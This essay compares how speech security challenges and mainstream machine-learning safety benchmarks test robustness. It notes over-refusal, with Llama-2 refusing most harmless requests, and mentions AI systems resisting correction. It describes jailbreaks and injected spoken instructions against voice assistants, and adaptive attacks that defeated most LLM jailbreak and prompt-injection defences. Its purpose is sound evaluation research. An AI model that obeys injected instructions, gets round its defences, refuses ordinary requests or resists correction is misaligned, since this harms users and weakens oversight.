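A jailbreak can do more harm when an assistant is connected to a user's email, bank or front door than when it only produces text or speech, because the assistant can take actions that the user can't undo. Feng and colleagues cite VoiceAgentBench, a 2026 benchmark for voice assistants that use tools, and warn that a jailbreak could trigger unauthorised commands. They also describe tests in which an attacker inserts a malicious instruction partway through an ordinary spoken conversation, or tries to make the model comply by repeatedly insisting that it is mistaken.

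Someone other than the user can attack an assistant that listens continuously, making its owner the victim. In most jailbreak studies, the person speaking wants the harmful answer, but this kind of assistant may also pick up a television, a visitor or a voice in a video, as Alexa did with a news broadcast in 2017. Refusal training is a poor defence here, because "unlock the front door" is an acceptable request from the right person. The assistant has to identify the speaker, so it depends on speaker verification and is exposed to all its weaknesses.

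Tool use would make part of the evaluation easier because researchers could check records of what the assistant did, such as whether it sent money, instead of using a language model to judge its answer. They would still have to decide which actions the user had authorised.

### Commercial models

Commercial models have generally done better than open ones. In JALMBench, plain spoken requests succeeded 3.3% of the time on GPT-4o-Audio and 5.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, against an average of 21.5% for all 12 models. AudioTrust used GPT-4o and Qwen3 as judges, and both gave GPT-4o Audio at least 98.8 out of 100 in every safety category. For attacks in a business setting, GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.8, but Qwen3 gave it 82.6.

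These scores don't mean that the models can resist a determined attacker. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio also failed against the strongest attack in JALMBench. Outside researchers usually can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, so a good score for a product may not apply to the same model in another company's application.

The benchmarks also predate the conversational systems that companies released in 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, and Feng and colleagues tested only open models. An attacker could interrupt a conversational system or talk over it, and benchmarks that submit one complete recording and wait for an answer do not test this.

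### How much of the work comes from speech researchers

Speech researchers worked on these jailbreaks from the start. Raghuveer Peri, SpeechGuard's first-listed author, had earlier co-written a paper on attacks and defences for speaker recognition. Several of the Amazon researchers behind SpeechGuard later presented a training-based defence at Interspeech 2025. Zhizheng Wu, who led the first ASVspoof publications, is one of AudioTrust's many co-authors.

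Most of the published work has appeared elsewhere. Feng and colleagues' bibliography includes 26 published papers, not counting preprints, on the safety of models that take audio. A few of these papers also cover other kinds of input.

| Type of venue | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL) | 11 |
| Machine learning and general AI (NeurIPS, ICLR, AAAI, COLM) | 9 |
| Speech and signal processing (Interspeech, ICASSP) | 3 |
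| Security and dependable systems | 2 |
| Data mining | 1 |

Counting papers by venue understates the role of speech researchers, who also publish at language conferences. SpeechGuard appeared at ACL, and EMNLP published an attack on spoken language models by some of the Muting Whisper researchers. Still, the venues are very different from those for early attacks on speech recognition, most of which appeared at security conferences. People who study language models would naturally lead the work on jailbreaks, since a jailbreak is a failure of the language model's training.

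Researchers who work on spoofing and those who work on jailbreaks do not always recognise each other's problems. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives LlamaPartialSpoof as its example of a benchmark for attacks on models that take speech. That dataset tests whether a detector can find fake passages in a recording, so it belongs with the spoofing challenges. A model could do well on it and still agree to any harmful request.

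## How the field's threat models, benchmarks and norms compare with mainstream machine-learning safety

Researchers who study jailbreaks of spoken language models took most of their methods from work on text, which grew out of research on images. Three public benchmarks show how mainstream machine-learning safety researchers test models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their resistance to small changes in a picture. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) measure how often an attacker can make a language model comply with a harmful request. The table compares these benchmarks with two speech challenges.

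| | ASVspoof 5 | VoicePrivacy 2024 | RobustBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's goal** | pass off fake speech as genuine | identify an anonymised speaker | make a classifier mislabel an image | get harmful output | get harmful output |
| **Attacker's knowledge** | stand-in systems only | the anonymiser and its output | everything about the model | depends on the attack | depends on the attack |
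| **Attacker's means** | speech generators and two kinds of filter | a verifier trained on anonymised speech | pixel changes below a fixed limit | 18 methods, using text or images | text prompts |
| **Fixed or adaptive** | fixed before teams enter | retrained for each anonymiser by a standard recipe | standard attack, with adaptive ones welcome | standard methods, many of them optimised on each model | open to adaptive attacks |
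| **Main metric** | detection cost | attacker's equal error rate | accuracy under attack | attack success rate | attack success rate |
| **False alarms** | included in the cost | no direct equivalent, but separate scores for lost words and emotion | separate figure for accuracy on normal images | outside the main score | separate refusal rate on harmless requests |
| **Test data** | teams get the audio without labels | teams process the recordings themselves | public | public, with a rule against tuning on it | public, including successful jailbreaks |

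Compared with mainstream machine-learning safety, speech security has a mixed record. Spoofing challenges up to 2022 used fixed attacks that specialists had prepared in advance, and ASVspoof 5 added attackers who could tune their attacks against surrogate systems. Security researchers attacked speech recognition with full access to the model, and speaker verification researchers adopted their attacks and later some of their stricter tests. The VoicePrivacy organisers retrain their attacker on each anonymiser's output. Companies deciding whether to release cloned voices relied largely on tests that outsiders could not repeat. Most jailbreak studies of spoken models use written requests read aloud by a synthetic voice.

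### Perturbations of a limited size

In the standard image test, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues let the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier withstands attack on this image if

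f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose largest entry is at most 8/255

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. Another RobustBench leaderboard limits the overall size of the change instead:

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ 0.5

An attacker who spreads this change evenly across the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by only about 2 steps out of 255, but can move a single value by 127 steps if the whole change is concentrated there.

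The limits on perturbations are small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so scoring can be automatic, and nobody has to check whether an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of limit for audio in 2018. But most spoofing doesn't involve small changes to a recording. A cloned voice can say a new sentence, so a test with bounded perturbations would leave out nearly everything that ASVspoof covers. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

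Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it, so a poor attack overstates how robust the model is.

### AutoAttack

The most popular attack on image models repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error, using a fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two common reasons why it fails: a badly chosen step size, and a model so certain of its answers that the calculated effect of changing a pixel rounds to zero. A developer can cause the second problem, even by accident, by multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant, which leaves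 the model's decisions unchanged but gives the attack no direction to follow.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of the popular attack that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
2. The same attack with a measure of error that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
3. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. A black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help.

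Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, one attack makes it mislabel 30 of these, and another makes it mislabel a different 30. Its average accuracy across the two attacks is 60%, but its robust accuracy is 30%, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on each image. The ASVspoof 2015 ranking, by contrast, used an average over attacks.

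Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench uses it as its standard evaluation.

To keep that evaluation reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models that give an attacker no usable gradient, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such designs often stop the usual attacks without making the model much more robust. But the restriction may also exclude defences that work. It would rule out partly random feature compression, the best defence in the 2022 speaker-recognition comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues.

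RobustBench also issues a warning when the black-box attack breaks noticeably more images than the other attacks could. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who sees only scores, so such a result means something has probably gone wrong. In one such case, a model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and restarting the black-box attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

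### Attackers who know the defence

Much of the mainstream's distrust of fixed tests goes back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient from the attacker. These defences left the models' mistakes in place, and they circumvented all seven.

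One defence replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, turning 0.66 into 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually left the string the same, so an attacker could not calculate whether to raise or lower the value. Athalye and colleagues replaced this stepped encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient and used the real defence for everything else. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Another team had resized and padded images at random and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the random choices reduced that model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

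The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, though neither gave complete protection.

Athalye and colleagues consider an attack adaptive only if it is constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to respond. They compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data. They also argue that a test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, since a defence that merely makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.

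That last argument needs some care when applied to speech systems, because a bank's limit on failed calls is a legitimate part of the threat model as long as the attacker can't practise on a copy of the system.

By 2020 nearly all developers of image defences tested them against some kind of adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from recent conferences, using existing techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. RobustBench balances this need against the need for comparable figures by testing every defence with AutoAttack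 and also listing the lowest accuracy that anyone else has measured.

### The same argument for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to twelve defences for language models. Some protect against jailbreaks, others against prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as an email, hijacks an assistant's task. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program.

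The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two defences that rearrange or mark the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist known attacks rose from 2% to 96%. Another defence includes a hidden check, and attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they did not know about it and 95% of the time when they did.

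Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 human attackers. On a selection of the tests, a search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because only one of the many participants had to succeed. Still, it suggests that there is no equivalent of AutoAttack for language models, meaning a program that needs little compute and reliably beats human attackers.

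These experiments used text, but judging by their results, the defensive prompt that Feng and colleagues tested on spoken language models would probably do worse against attackers who had studied it.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Mazeika and colleagues collected 510 harmful behaviours for HarmBench, 110 of them involving an image, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all of them. They also found that the length of the model's answer, which earlier papers had not standardised, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this length. To separate compliance from capability, it counts an answer as harmful if it is a clear attempt at the requested behaviour, even if code in the answer would not run.

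JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, but Chao and colleagues paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A model that refuses any prompt containing alarming words will refuse both.

Llama-2, an open model from Meta, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Three of the four attacks almost never worked on it, but the fourth succeeded 90% of the time, so its high refusal rate gave little protection against the strongest attack. Chao and colleagues describe the refusal rate as a simple sanity check and flag only entries that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests.

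The ASVspoof 5 cost formula would penalise such behaviour much more heavily. A spoofing detector that rejected 60% of genuine speech would have a cost of at least 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, which is worse than having no detector. The comparison is rough, because most users rarely make requests as sensitive as the harmless ones in JailbreakBench, but it shows how differently the two fields treat the inconvenience of a defence.

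To choose an automatic judge of whether answers were harmful, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The best candidate agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 56% for a rule based on set phrases. Meta's first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful answers. Jailbreak-AudioBench relies on a later version of Llama Guard, so its low attack success rates may partly depend on how much that version improved on the first.

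### What each kind of test has missed

The attacks in speech challenges are closer to ordinary crime than those in mainstream machine-learning safety, since most need only a speech generator, not access to a bank's model. Speech researchers also hide the answers until teams have submitted their scores. The HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests are public, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. One well-known jailbreak prompt worked 90% of the time on the open model Vicuna and never on the GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was popular. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how the GPT models handle less famous prompts.

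Explicit costs are another advantage, because they help a bank judge whether a detector is worth having. RobustBench reports accuracy on normal images as well as under attack, but its leaderboards contain only robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that robustness still comes with a substantial loss of accuracy, especially on harder datasets. Croce and colleagues found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21% for robust models and 4% for an ordinary one, but they reported this calibration result as a side analysis, and it does not affect the RobustBench ranking. The ASVspoof 5 ranking also left calibration out, but the organisers separately published costs at a threshold fixed in advance.

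When a benchmark's attacks are fixed, detectors can score well by relying on accidental features of the data, as they did with the silences in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset. An attacker who could edit the fake speech and see the detector's scores might have quickly found this weakness by adding a pause. Hiding the test labels does not prevent such problems, because the test set can share accidental features with the training data.

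In most speech challenges, teams keep their systems and submit only scores, whereas RobustBench entrants give their models to the organisers, who run the attacks. The models need not be public. Organisers can't design an attack on a particular system from its scores alone, so the usual speech format almost rules out adaptive testing.

A challenge could combine both approaches if teams submitted their software, as in the format NIST began piloting for speaker recognition in 2024. Organisers could then keep the recordings hidden, optimise new fakes against each finalist's detector and still score the results with an explicit cost function. This format would take far more work than the present one, and companies might be unwilling to hand over commercial detectors.

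### Disclosure, attack code and credit

Security researchers traditionally warn the owner of a vulnerable system before publishing an attack. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they attacked and offered them code or examples. All but one team replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack so others could check the results and test new defences.

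Language-model researchers have followed a similar practice, though they worry more about misuse. Chao and colleagues shared their jailbreaks with leading AI companies before publishing them. They justify the release by noting that most attack code is already public, that search engines offer most of the same harmful information, and that developers can train models on the prompts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attack program but consider it more dangerous to let companies rely on defences that only appear to work. Mazeika and colleagues also released their data and code, but removed potentially harmful details from the background material. For copyrighted works, they published only hashes, which can be used to confirm a match without revealing the text.

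The ASVspoof 5 organisers share their attack protocols only on request, which is more cautious than the usual practice for image attacks. This caution is justified because instructions for making convincing voice clones that evade detectors would help someone defraud real people, whereas a program that breaks an academic image classifier harms hardly anyone directly. The argument is weaker for the two adversarial filters, since published papers had already described both.

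Speech organisers also keep new attacks secret to protect the test. Das and colleagues describe the unfamiliar attacks in ASVspoof test sets as "surprises", which work only if participants don't know about them beforehand. This secrecy ends with the challenge, whereas security researchers keep a vulnerability secret until somebody repairs it, to protect the system's users.

The fields also give credit differently. ASVspoof ranks teams under codes such as T45, and its policy says the organisers may not reveal a team's name or members if the team submits no valid description of its system. Wang and colleagues show the results of such entries without even a code. RobustBench is stricter. It requires a public paper for every entry, and its leaderboard shows the paper's title next to the model's accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues give each defence they broke its own section, with the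 defence's name in the heading.

Anonymity makes it safer to enter an unusual system that may fail, which was NIST's reason for restricting comparisons between named rivals. But a company could also enter a detector, do badly, submit no description and keep selling the product without customers learning of the result. Public criticism of named defences has probably made machine learning researchers more careful, as the rapid spread of adaptive testing between 2017 and 2020 suggests, but those thirteen defences still failed.

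### Two meanings of "safety"

Speech researchers have mostly studied harms from the misuse of a person's voice, such as an impostor getting into an account, a scammer asking for money in a relative's cloned voice, or a recording revealing who is speaking. The victim is usually a particular person, and the system under test often controls access or detects fake speech.

HarmBench groups harms by what a model might help somebody do. Its categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or illegal drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Some of these overlap with the speech field's concerns, since a fraudster can use a language model to write a script and a cloned voice to read it. But the benchmark also covers larger harms than a failed voice check is likely to cause.

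A separate concern is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists attempts to correct it. HarmBench and JailbreakBench do not test for this, because every test begins with a person's harmful request. A model could refuse all those requests and still be unsafe in this sense. Because much of mainstream safety testing is also about human misuse, the two fields are closer than a contrast between "fraud" and "AI takeover" would suggest.

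Some speech researchers have worked on dangerous assistance since the first jailbreak tests of spoken models in 2024. This work may come closest to loss of control in a 2026 study by Ivry and Watanabe, cited by Feng and colleagues, of malicious instructions inserted into a conversation. An assistant that obeys one is no longer under its user's control, but it is serving an attacker and has no aims of its own, so this is still a security problem.

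Interspeech has held special sessions on the older concerns: spoofing in 2013, the attacker's perspective on speaker verification in 2020, and tracing fake speech to its source in 2025. But sessions are a poor measure of what individual researchers worry about, because someone trained in speech who wanted to study loss of control would probably publish at a machine learning conference, where most of the relevant reviewers and readers are.

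Some of the speech field's methods could be useful in mainstream machine-learning safety. A monitor that scans an AI agent's actions for sabotage has the same problem as a bank's spoofing detector: real cases should be rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Detection costs and calibrated scores account for this rarity, which an attack success rate does not.

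### Why the fields differ

The best-supported explanation is habit. ASVspoof took its basic format from NIST, and Wang and colleagues cite a NIST evaluation plan as the source of the detection cost they used in the latest edition. Their interest in calibration also comes from speaker verification, as well as from forensic voice comparison, where experts report how much more probable a recording is under one explanation than another. Mainstream habits have spread in the same way. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench, which uses RobustBench's code for its website. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018, 2020 and 2025 papers on adaptive attacks, as well as the best-known early attack on speech recognition.

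ASVspoof 5 also provides direct evidence of the influence of the telephone and of customers who use voice biometrics. Its organisers describe the scenario for joint systems as telephone or internet calls, and they left out recordings compressed with formats that phone networks don't use. A service that has to let real customers through needs to know the consequences of rejecting them. This doesn't explain everything, since the task for standalone detectors also includes forensics and disinformation on social media.

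The source of the attacks probably mattered too. Das and colleagues note that speech synthesis developers may not think of their work as attack technology, just as knife makers don't think of theirs as murder technology. This helps explain why so few attacks in spoofing challenges are adapted to the defence.

Technical differences also mattered, at least at first. Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that results from images did not carry over to speech because speech systems process their input differently. These differences may have delayed a standard attack for audio, but they cannot explain why the organisers of spoofing challenges did not adopt informed attackers after researchers showed in 2019 that attacks on spoofing detectors worked.

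There is only weak evidence that funding shaped the threat models. Public research funders in Japan, France, Finland and Hong Kong supported ASVspoof 5, partly through a Finnish project named SPEECHFAKES. RobustBench's funders included the German government, the US National Science Foundation and several US military research offices. One JailbreakBench author held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which has long been interested in risks from advanced AI. These acknowledgements show that the funders differed, but not that any of them chose a threat model. A US defence programme did pay for adaptive tests of speaker recognition at Johns Hopkins. This is the clearest sign that a sponsor's interest in deception can bring the stricter standard into speech research, but it is a single case.

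VoicePrivacy is evidence that the culture of speech research alone does not explain the field's threat models. It shares some organisers with ASVspoof, yet it adopted an informed attacker within two editions, for legal and practical reasons that apply less to spoofing detectors.
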